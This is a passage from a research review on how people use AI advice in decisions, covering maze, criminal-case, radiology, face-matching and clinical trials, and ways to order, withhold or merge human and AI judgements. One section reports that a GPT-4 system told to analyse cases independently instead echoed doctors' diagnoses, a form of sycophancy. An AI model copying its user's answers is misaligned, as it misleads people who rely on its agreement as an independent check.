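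A simple calculation shows how this works. If the AI is right with probability *p*, checking catches a share *q* of its errors, and a correct answer is worth *b*, then checking gains

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *b*

on average. It is worth doing only if this exceeds the cost of the time and effort. Suppose the AI is wrong on one case in five and checking catches every error. If a correct answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth ten cents per case, but if it pays one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent. The gain also shrinks as the AI improves. With a 98%-accurate AI and a 50-cent reward, it is one cent, so people who check less as the AI gets better may be responding sensibly to their incentives.

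Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In a pilot, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time and explained its choice by highlighting a path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following the path instead of solving the maze.

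The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not measurably in small and medium ones. An exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy in the largest mazes. This fits the idea that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the task, since solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking a path through it, while solving a large one takes much more. With the path written out in words ("left, up, right") instead, people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation.

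The researchers then made the errors more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. In another study, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they over-relied less when the reward was higher. This suggests that people are able to resist the AI's suggestions.

The same account helps explain the mixed results on forcing. With a 30-second wait, people no longer save time by accepting advice immediately, but the wait doesn't make checking any easier. It should therefore help when the evidence is in front of them, as in the meal photographs, and do little when the evidence is hard to find. The psychiatric result fits this account too, although it is easier to explain results after the fact than to predict them.

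In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested showing people only part of the AI's solution, so that they had to work out the rest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but that complete solutions reduced it more. If the main benefit came from making people work, partial solutions should have done better, but complete solutions were presumably easier to check.

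The effort of checking doesn't explain every failure to catch wrong advice. In the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, five students opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The maze errors were also unusually easy to recognise because a wrong path visibly crosses a wall, whereas a chatbot can support a false claim with an argument that looks sound. Software that can turn a path blue where it goes wrong has already detected the error, so it could withhold the answer instead.

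Most real tasks are harder to check than a maze but easier to check than a psychiatric assessment. A chatbot that answers a question about a contract could quote the relevant sentence beside each claim, which would let the user check it in seconds. A pause before an unsupported claim would give her nothing to check. But if the quotation is accurate and the chatbot has missed an exception ten pages later, checking the quotation will only make her more confident in the wrong answer. To catch the omission, she has to read the contract herself, which the chatbot was supposed to spare her.

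## Does judging the case first protect a person's own judgement?

Judging first requires people to record an answer before they see the AI's, so they have to do at least some of the work, which a forced pause doesn't ensure. It was one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. Other researchers have compared it with showing the AI's advice from the start, using criminal cases, loans, X-rays and written medical cases.

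### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one gets. A buyer who sees a car advertised at £9,000 may offer £8,000, though she would have offered £6,000 if she had valued it before reading the advert. AI advice can have the same effect. A radiologist who reads "87% likely to be cancer" before looking at the scan may settle on 75%, though she would have said 30% on her own.

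If she records her 30% first, she starts from her own reading of the scan. She can also see from the gap between her figure and the AI's that the case needs another look, which she might have missed if she had seen the scan and the advice together.

But the radiologist's own answer can become an anchor too. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, list several reasons people find it hard to reverse a decision: they have put effort into it, they dislike admitting a mistake, and they tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think. People who do reverse a decision also tend to regret it more, even if the reversal improved the outcome. So if the scan does show cancer, having committed to 30% may stop her from correcting herself.

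In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether judging first helps when the AI is wrong. They gave 150 Spanish adults three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, all pointing to the same verdict. A simulated AI agreed with the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment and then gave their own verdict. The other group gave their verdict before they saw the AI's assessment.

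| | AI first | Judging first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict correct, case where the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own verdicts both correct, two cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Correct after confirming or changing the AI's wrong assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The top two rows compare people who had seen the AI's assessment with people who had not, and show how strongly it improved or worsened their verdicts. The bottom row is the fairer test of judging first, because by then both groups had seen the wrong assessment. The group that judged first was only nine points ahead, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.26). In that group, 49 of 74 people had the right verdict before they saw the AI's assessment, and 32 had it afterwards.

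Few people accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright (10 of those who judged first and 15 of the others). Most of those who answered wrongly chose "medium" probability of guilt, halfway between the AI's assessment and the witness statements. This looks more like anchoring than blind trust, and judging the case first didn't prevent it.

### Forecasts about defendants and borrowers

The best result for judging first comes from Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They recruited 1,156 people online to estimate how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss court before their trial, and 732 to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant made forecasts about 40 real people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's forecast with each case, and some made their own forecast before seeing the AI's, then forecast again.

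Green and Chen scored each forecast as one minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast that a borrower has an 80% chance of defaulting scores 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, if the borrower defaults and 0.36 if the borrower repays. A forecast of 50% scores 0.75 either way.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
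| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| AI's forecast shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judging first: initial forecast | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judging first: final forecast | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| AI alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both tasks, people who judged the case before seeing the AI's forecast did better than people who saw the forecast at once. The differences were statistically significant but small. In the task about defendants, Green and Chen calculate that making the AI about 0.9% better would have had the same effect. With both designs, people did better than they did without the AI, but the AI alone still scored highest.

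The initial forecasts, which participants made before seeing the AI's forecast for that case, already showed about two-thirds of the total gain over people working alone when the cases were defendants, and three-quarters when they were borrowers. Green and Chen think people learned from the AI's forecasts on earlier cases. That is a benefit, but it has little to do with protecting people's judgement from the AI. These participants began with almost no skill to protect, since people working alone did about as well as someone answering 50% every time.

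Judging first also didn't help people tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's forecast no more weight when it was accurate than when it was not. But judging first did reduce a racial bias in how people used the advice. When people saw the AI's forecast from the start, their own forecasts tended to be higher than the AI's for black defendants and lower for white ones, with a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Among people who judged first, the gap was 0.6 points.

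### Radiologists who answered first

Experts have more knowledge to protect and may be more attached to their first answers. Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave a percentage for each finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's ratings from the start. The other eight gave their own answers before seeing the ratings and could then revise them.

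| | AI shown at once | Judging first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only the findings on which radiologists tend to agree, where the correct answer is most certain. The radiologists who judged first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they avoided more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. The AI alone was right on 94% of all findings, a higher share than either group.

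Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, though. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. Radiologists in both groups missed slightly fewer findings than the AI (16% when they saw the AI's output at once and 17% when they judged first, against 18%) but raised more false alarms (8% and 9%, against 6%).

The red triangles provide clearer evidence of anchoring. A finding that the AI rated at 60% had a triangle, while one rated at 59%, almost the same, did not. Radiologists who saw the AI's ratings immediately reported 20% of findings rated just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%. Some of the rise in both groups probably reflects real differences between the findings, but the extra 13 percentage points in the first group look like the effect of the triangle.

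That effect was mostly limited to findings that weren't urgent. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). These radiologists seem to have been more careful with critical findings, even when they didn't have to answer first.

The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's advice, or 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. The AI therefore barely affected their accuracy, which must already have been within a percentage point of their final 90%. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

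Radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, against 22% for those who saw the AI's ratings at once. Perhaps radiologists who had already made up their minds saw the disagreement as the AI's mistake, while the others saw it as a reason for doubt. The estimates are uncertain because the groups were small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But if the pattern is real, judging first weakens one of the main benefits of the AI's disagreement, which is that it prompts someone to check.

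A smaller study had a similar result. Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?* describes an experiment in which three radiologists read 500 breast ultrasound images. The AI's advice changed their judgements much less when it came after their own reading than when it came with the image. The researchers suspected that confirmation bias was the reason.

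### A trial with an AI that writes a synthesis

The veterinary radiologists saw only percentages and triangles. A second look might be more worthwhile if the AI gave its reasons and responded to the person's reasons. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine and just over half still in training. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues used. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps.

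The system was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a clinician. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned whole sessions of participants to one of two orders:

- **AI first (27 doctors):** the doctor pasted in the case, read the AI's analysis and then wrote an answer.
- **AI second (43 doctors):** the doctor wrote an answer using conventional resources such as Google or medical databases, then pasted in both the case and the answer. After reading the AI's analysis, the doctor could revise the answer or keep it.

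In both orders, the AI could also write a synthesis, which was a table listing each diagnosis, whether the doctor or the AI had suggested it, and a short critique. Doctors could then discuss the case with the AI before submitting a final answer.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives the AI's own score as 90%, which appears to be the median (89.5%) rather than the average. There was no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI only after answering.

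Scores were higher with the AI than with conventional resources in both orders, by 9.9 points when the AI came first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points when it came second (4.0 to 9.6). The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group, but the difference was not statistically significant (−1.7 to 7.6, *p* = 0.22), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. The trial found augmentation but no synergy, since neither group scored higher than the AI alone or differed significantly from it.

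The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect the patient. This was a secondary result, but it suggests that judging first may have made these doctors' answers worse. That isn't surprising, because the AI alone scored 12 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, so being drawn towards its answer will usually help. The published scores don't separate the AI's good advice from its bad advice, so they can't show whether judging first helped doctors resist its errors.

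The doctors who judged first did use the AI's advice, unlike the veterinary radiologists. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The written critiques may have given them better reasons to change their minds. It is also easier to add a diagnosis to a list than to admit that an X-ray finding isn't there.

In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to ordinary GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on the same cases by only two points. Everett and colleagues attribute their larger gains to the collaborative design, which is plausible because unaided doctors scored almost the same in both trials. But experience with AI could also explain some of the difference, since 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

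### When the AI copies the clinician

A second opinion is useful because it is formed separately. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it hadn't. They checked 58 cases, half in which the AI went first and half in which the doctor did. When the AI went second, its analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it went first, its analysis included all three diagnoses that a doctor in the other group had given for the same case only 3% of the time.

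The instruction probably failed because the doctor's answer was already in the AI's input. A language model's output depends on all of its input, and an instruction to ignore part of it doesn't remove that part's influence. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train them on human ratings that favour agreeable answers.

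An AI that sometimes repeats a doctor's answer could be a much weaker check on it. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, both are right on 72 and both are wrong on two, so when they agree they are right 97% of the time. The AI also disagrees with 18 of the doctor's 20 errors. If the AI instead repeats the doctor's answer on half the questions and answers independently on the rest, they are right only 87% of the time when they agree, and the AI disagrees with just nine of the 20 errors.

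A doctor who doesn't know about the copying would treat the AI's agreement as much stronger confirmation than it is. The effect in the trial may have been smaller than in this example, because the AI listed five possible diagnoses and so could include all three of the doctor's and still rank a better one first. The 58 cases also came from only two of the six patients.

The copying also makes it harder to compare the two orders. When doctors judged first, their answers influenced the AI's advice, while the other doctors got advice based only on the case. Doctors who judged first also saw the synthesis automatically, but it was optional for the rest. The three-point difference between the groups therefore reflects more than whether doctors judged the case before or after seeing the advice.

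Software could prevent the copying by sending the AI only the case and saving its analysis before the doctor enters an answer. The doctor could still judge the case first, because the analysis would stay hidden until the doctor had answered. The software could also merge the two independent answers by a rule instead of asking the doctor to reconsider.

### Showing the AI's answer only when it disagrees

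Even an independent AI can't correct a mistake that it shares with the person. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one version, people saw the AI's answer with each pair. In another, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answer. Most of the figures below are calculated from the published shares of each kind of response.

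| | All pairs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's first answers, unaided | 88.3% | 89.4% | 74.4% |
| AI shown at once | 92.3% | 94.0% | 71.7% |
| Judging first, AI shown on disagreement | 93.2% | 95.7% | 62.4% |
| AI alone | 92.5% | 100% | 0% |

People who judged the case first scored less than one point higher than the AI alone, and not significantly higher than people who saw the AI's answer at once. They accepted more of the AI's correct answers but did worse when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what supporters of judging first would expect.

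Kokje and colleagues attribute the poor result on the AI's errors to the quarter of those pairs on which the person had made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. They report that judging first does better without these pairs. But leaving them out removes mistakes only from the group that judged first, although people who saw the AI's answer at once presumably found some of the same pairs difficult. The shared mistakes were also already in people's first answers, so they don't explain why accuracy then fell from 74.4% to 62.4%. It fell because people gave up correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

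People in the face-matching study changed 44% of the answers that the AI disputed, while the veterinary radiologists changed only 5%. The face-matching participants had spent only a few seconds on each pair and had no professional reputation to defend, so they probably felt less committed to their first answers. An AI that appears only when it disagrees may also seem more persuasive than one that comments on every case.

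### Second readers and concurrent readers in radiology

Radiologists have faced the same choice for much longer with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes two main ways to use it. Software used as a second reader shows its marks only after the radiologist has read the scan, while software used as a concurrent reader shows them from the start.

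The second-reader order gives the radiologist a chance to find what she missed. If she adds findings after seeing the marks but never removes any, she will catch more disease and also raise more false alarms. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* reports this pattern for experienced radiologists checking CT scans of the bowel for polyps, small growths that can become cancer. They identified 57.5% of patients with polyps before seeing the marks and 64.4% afterwards. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, which could be chance. For 100 patients with polyps and 100 without, this means six or seven more patients correctly identified and two more false alarms.

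The drawback was larger in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, in which 19 radiologists read old mammograms originally reported as normal, including some from women later found to have cancer. Software marks raised the share of these cancers they caught from 32.2% to 42.1%, but also raised the share of women without cancer they would have recalled for more tests from 16.9% to 23.9%. The software marked the cancer in only 16 of 31 cases and put at least one mark on most of the mammograms from women without cancer, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer.

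About a quarter of the women in that study had cancer, which makes the trade-off look better than it would in ordinary screening. If five women in 1,000 had such a cancer, the same changes would lead to roughly 140 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found.

Showing marks from the start mainly saves time. According to the thoracic imaging guide, several studies found that reading was faster this way than when marks appeared only after the radiologist's own search, and accuracy was only slightly worse, but the evidence on chest CT is limited and mixed. Radiologists who see marks from the start may search unmarked areas less carefully. In the breast-screening study that Sánchez describes, readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed when they read with its help than when they read without it. A radiologist who finishes her own search before seeing any marks should be less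 vulnerable to such misses.

*The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* describes an experiment in which people, not software, made the early marks. Radiologists looked for small growths on lung scans with and without marks from radiographers, the staff who usually take the scans. With the marks, they found 90.8% of the growths instead of 77.5%, and their average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes. Both gains would appeal to a busy department, but false positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. These numbers may not carry over to marks made by software.

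Some researchers have tried showing radiologists the software's marks first and still having them search the scan themselves. *Single CT Appointment for Double Lung and Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a 2022 review, describes a method in which the radiologist checks the software's marks on a bowel scan and then reads the scan unassisted. The review says this substantially shortens the reading, which takes an experienced radiologist 30 minutes on average. *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, a trial protocol, describes a quicker version, in which the radiologist rapidly searches the unmarked areas for large masses, which the software is poor at detecting. The researchers expected this to find as much as second-reader use in less time. Although the radiologist's search comes second, it can still add something because it targets this weakness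 in the software.

### When the order helps

Whether judging first improves accuracy depends largely on how often the AI is right. In the veterinary study, judging first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. If those effects held at every level of AI accuracy, judging first would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than two-thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. Judging first could still be worthwhile with that AI if accepting one of its errors did at least eight times as much harm as rejecting one of its correct answers.

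The exact threshold is uncertain because the study was small. Green and Chen's results also show that judging first can help even when the AI is clearly better than the person, but their participants seem to have gained mostly by learning from the AI. A specialist who is already good at the task has less to learn from it and may be more reluctant to change her first answer.

Judging first also works only if people put real effort into their first judgement. A doctor who knows that the AI's answer is one click away can enter the first diagnosis that comes to mind, and may then defend it. Everett and colleagues made this harder by asking for evidence for and against each diagnosis. The veterinary radiologists' form had every finding set to "absent" by default, so they could have moved on without considering some of them. A hospital can check for this problem by comparing doctors' first answers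 with those the same doctors give when no AI is available. If the first answers are much worse, the doctors are probably not putting real effort into them.

Judging the case first sometimes takes longer. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image in either order. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging first added 57 seconds per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds. At that rate, 20 cases would take about half an hour longer. The extra time may be reasonable for a difficult diagnosis that a doctor would have worked through anyway. A screening radiologist with a hundred mostly normal scans to read might better spend it on a second look at the few that are hard to judge.

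## Is it better to withhold the AI's answer or keep the two judgements apart?

People who judge a case first still have to decide what to do with the AI's advice. The veterinary radiologists mostly ignored it, and the people matching faces gave up correct answers because of it. Designers can try to make this step easier by withholding the AI's answer and giving only its reasons, or by showing the answer only on cases where it is likely to help. They can also remove the step by having the person and the AI judge separately and using a rule to merge their answers, or by sending each case to just one of them.

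The evidence is stronger for keeping the judgements apart, mainly because even experts are bad at combining an AI's evidence with their own. But separate judgements leave difficult questions about who makes the final decision.

### Reasons or questions without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, cite an experiment in which people navigated with a map that marked their position, with or without arrows showing where to turn. They navigated equally well with both versions but learned more about their surroundings without the arrows. Gajos and Mamykina wanted to know whether withholding an AI's answer would have the same effect.

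In their experiments, people chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up three times: in a test beforehand, in a question with help, and in a test of what people had learned. The help came from a simulated AI, which gave either an answer with an explanation or just the explanation ("Avocados are a significant source of fat").

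The table shows how much people improved on the first test, as an average share of the possible improvement. The figures in brackets are for facts on which the same people had no AI and were told only whether they were right.

| What the AI gave | People | Question with help | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation at once | 251 | 34% (17%) | 21% (19%) |
| Answer and explanation after judging first | 268 | 39% (11%) | 12% (16%) |
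| Explanation only | 221 | 42% (16%) | 34% (14%) |

All three designs helped people with the question in front of them, but only the explanation without an answer measurably improved their later scores. A repeat of the third experiment gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina had expected judging first to help people learn too. They suggest that people given an answer may simply have accepted or rejected it, while those given only a fact had to work out which meal it favoured. The final test came in the same short session, so it measured only immediate learning. People with a high need for cognition learned more from the explanations alone than others did (39% against 26%).

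The AI in these experiments was always right, though participants were told that it sometimes made mistakes. So the experiments can't show whether withholding the answer reduces over-reliance. They do show a lot of under-reliance. People who saw the AI's answers immediately made only a third of the improvement they could have made by always following them.

The effect of a faulty explanation is hard to predict. If the AI mentioned the avocado in one meal but missed the butter in the other, someone working out the answer for herself might notice the butter. But if the AI stated that lentils contain no protein, someone who didn't know this was false would reason her way to the wrong answer, and might trust it more because she had worked it out herself.

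Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, turned explanations into questions. Suppose a politician argues that unemployment rose after the minimum wage went up, so the minimum wage must have caused the rise. The explanation would be that one event can follow another without being caused by it. Readers given a question would instead be asked whether anything else could have raised unemployment, and would have to find the flaw themselves.

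In their experiment, 204 people judged the logic of statements about divisive social issues. They were significantly better at recognising flawed statements with the questions than with no help or with ordinary AI explanations. The AI was always correct, so this is again evidence about how people use good information. Questions could also make people doubt sound arguments.

*Questions* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of questions for a "reflection machine", which would question decision-makers instead of recommending an answer. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, presents the format from Danry and colleagues as a way to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them on a system's actual users. The warning seems justified, because in BIT's taxi and meeting-room scenarios the chatbot that encouraged reflection helped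 less than the compulsory one that gave answers.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Withholding every answer loses the good advice along with the bad. Under selective display, the software decides case by case whether to show the AI's answer. (With a help button, the person decides.)

For each case, the software needs to estimate how likely the AI is to be right and how likely the person is to be right alone. It can base the first estimate on the AI's confidence, once someone has checked that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. It can base the second on the person's record on similar cases that they judged without the AI.

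For a yes-or-no question, call these chances *a* for the AI and *h* for the person. Suppose she adopts the AI's answer in a share *s* of their disagreements and can't tell which ones it is right about. Switching helps when the AI is right and she is wrong, and does harm when it's the other way round. The difference between the probabilities of those two situations is *a* − *h*, so seeing the advice changes her chance of being right by

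*s* × (*a* − *h*).

If a radiologist is right 80% of the time on some type of scan and switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, seeing an answer that is 95% likely to be right raises her accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Seeing one that is 60% likely to be right lowers it by ten. The software should therefore show her the first answer and hide the second. If she is good at spotting bad advice, it can also show her some answers that are less reliable than her own.

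An experiment with 227 radiologists supports the idea indirectly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each finding. Very low estimates brought their assessments closer to the verdict of a panel of specialists, but estimates near the middle of the scale made them less accurate. Seeing the estimates also made radiologists more accurate when they would have been unsure on their own, and less accurate when they would have been confident that a finding was absent.

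Hiding the uncertain estimates might therefore have kept most of the benefit and avoided much of the harm. But these radiologists always knew whether they were working with the AI, and none had to interpret a missing estimate.

People may misread that blank. Suppose 1,000 women have a screening scan and ten of them have cancer. The AI confidently clears 800 women, one of whom has cancer, and confidently flags 20, five of whom have cancer. It shows nothing for the other 180, four of whom have cancer. A woman in this last group is more than twice as likely as average to have cancer (2.2% against 1%). A radiologist who takes the blank to mean that the AI found nothing suspicious will look less carefully at the scans that most need her attention.

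In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, a blank meant that the AI agreed with the person, so people could reasonably find it reassuring. A hospital that uses selective display would have to explain what a blank means in its own system, and preferably show "AI not confident" on the screen. Even then, radiologists might start to treat every such case as difficult and every other case as easy.

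### Merging two separate judgements

If people are bad at weighing advice, a formula can do it for them. The person and the AI each give an answer and a confidence level without seeing the other's, and the formula gives more weight to whichever is more confident.

Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that a patient has a disease and an AI is 90% sure that he doesn't. If both confidence levels are accurate, the two opinions rest on independent evidence, and half of such patients have the disease, the formula can combine the opinions by multiplying their odds. The doctor's odds are 7 to 3 in favour and the AI's are 9 to 1 against, which gives 7 to 27, or a 21% chance that the patient has the disease. If the doctor had been 95% sure, the combined odds would have been 19 to 9 in favour, or a 68% chance, which supports her answer rather than the AI's.

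Over many cases, this can produce human-AI synergy. Suppose the doctor is sure of her answer in half of all cases, and is right on 90% of those and 60% of the rest. The AI is also sure in half of all cases, and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest. Alone, the doctor scores 75% and the AI 80%. If they are sure about unrelated sets of cases, the four combinations below are equally common:

| | Doctor sure | Doctor unsure |
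|---|---|---|
| AI sure | Use the AI's answer: 95% | Use the AI's answer: 95% |
| AI unsure | Use the doctor's answer: 90% | Use the AI's answer: 65% |

The average is 86%, six points better than the AI alone. The whole gain comes from the cases where the doctor is sure and the AI isn't. If both were unsure about the same half of the cases, the formula would always give the AI's answer and score 80%, the same as the AI alone.

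*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested a more elaborate formula on 4,800 distorted photographs of things like bears, boats and ovens. In the study, 145 people named the objects and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and five neural networks classified the same photographs. The researchers used photographs with known answers to estimate how confidence related to accuracy for people and for networks, then used the formula to label other photographs.

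Pairing a person with a network often worked better than pairing two people or two networks. Beating those pairs is normally harder than achieving synergy, because two people or two networks usually do better than one. The mixed pairs did well because their judgements were less alike. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

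Confidence levels also mattered. On the least distorted photographs, mixed pairs scored 93.3% when the formula used both confidence levels and corrected for typical mistakes, and 89.5% when it did neither. On the most distorted photographs, the scores were 74.8% and 63.6%. Asking people how sure they are takes little time, and doing so improved the results about as much as correcting for typical mistakes did.

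But mixed pairs came out ahead only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues calculate that the range of accuracy differences over which pairs come out ahead would be wider, though still limited, if the two judgements were completely unrelated. Berger and colleagues write that synergy is well documented whenever a formula combines independent judgements, in contrast to the poor average result when people receive advice. "Whenever" is too strong, since Steyvers and colleagues, whom they cite for this, also found pairs that fell short. Still, a formula has one clear advantage over a person because it can give the person's opinion almost no weight when the AI is much better.

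In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI's estimates alone were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that merged the AI's estimates with those the radiologists made without seeing them would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates and combined them with their own judgements, they were no more accurate on average than without the AI. The comparison probably overstates the formula's accuracy slightly, because Agarwal and colleagues appear to have fitted it to the same readings they used to score it.

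They also point out that people might respond strategically to such a system. A radiologist who is 80% sure of a cancer and thinks the formula underrates her could report 99%. If many radiologists did this, the confidence levels they report would become useless.

### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

An organisation can also ask for only one judgement per case, which saves the time of whoever isn't needed. This can also reduce errors, as in the earlier example of scans with implants. Agarwal and colleagues favour it for chest X-rays because of how their radiologists handled the AI's advice.

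The participants were professional radiologists, most of whom worked through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. Before starting, they learned how the AI compared with radiologists in earlier research and saw its output for 50 example patients. The researchers varied whether each radiologist saw the AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results, which the AI didn't use. Some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, in most cases at least two weeks apart. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

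Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the gap between the radiologists' own estimates and the AI's by 18%, but their average accuracy didn't improve, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how the advice should have changed the radiologist's mind. In a quarter of them, the AI's advice moved the radiologist's estimate an average of 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict. In the other three-quarters, it moved the estimate three or four points further away, which cancelled out the gain.

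To explain this, they modelled a radiologist's estimate after seeing the advice as

log(new odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(old odds).

The evidence from the AI is also on a log scale. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the AI added to what she already knew. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. For example, if a radiologist puts a finding at 30% and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by four, she should move to 63%, but with these weights she moves only to about 40%.

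This is under-reliance, and by itself it would only have made the advice less useful, because a small adjustment in the right direction is still an improvement. The harm came from radiologists also treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes this mistake in theory.

Ignoring this overlap can lead people to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding appears on 10% of X-rays, and a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow estimates the chance at 50%. The AI then gives 30%, and she raises her estimate because 30% is higher than the usual 10%. But the AI has processed the same shadow, and 30% may be low for an X-ray with a shadow like that, in which case she should lower her estimate. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when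 the AI's was between 20% and 60%, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues then used the results to calculate whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI should handle each case, given the AI's estimate. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the most accurate allocation led to fewer serious errors than having radiologists read everything, and saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading cost. It involved radiologists in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they worked without the AI. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its advice helped radiologists, but the AI alone did even better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its advice.

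If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the AI, so better training could change the conclusion. A newer AI could change it too, since the experiment used one published in 2019 that read only the image. The allocation was calculated from past readings, and no hospital has shown that it works in patient care. It deals with one finding at a time, but a radiologist usually checks an X-ray for everything. If the AI handles the lungs but a person still has to examine the heart, the hospital saves much less time.

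### Who settles a disagreement?

A formula can merge a radiologist's 95% estimate of the chance of cancer and an AI's 2% estimate into a single number, but someone still has to decide what happens to the patient. Few radiologists would send a woman home when they were almost certain she had cancer. If the radiologist can overrule the formula, she is again weighing the AI's estimate against her own, which brings back the mistakes the formula was meant to prevent. If she can't, it seems unfair to hold her responsible for the result.

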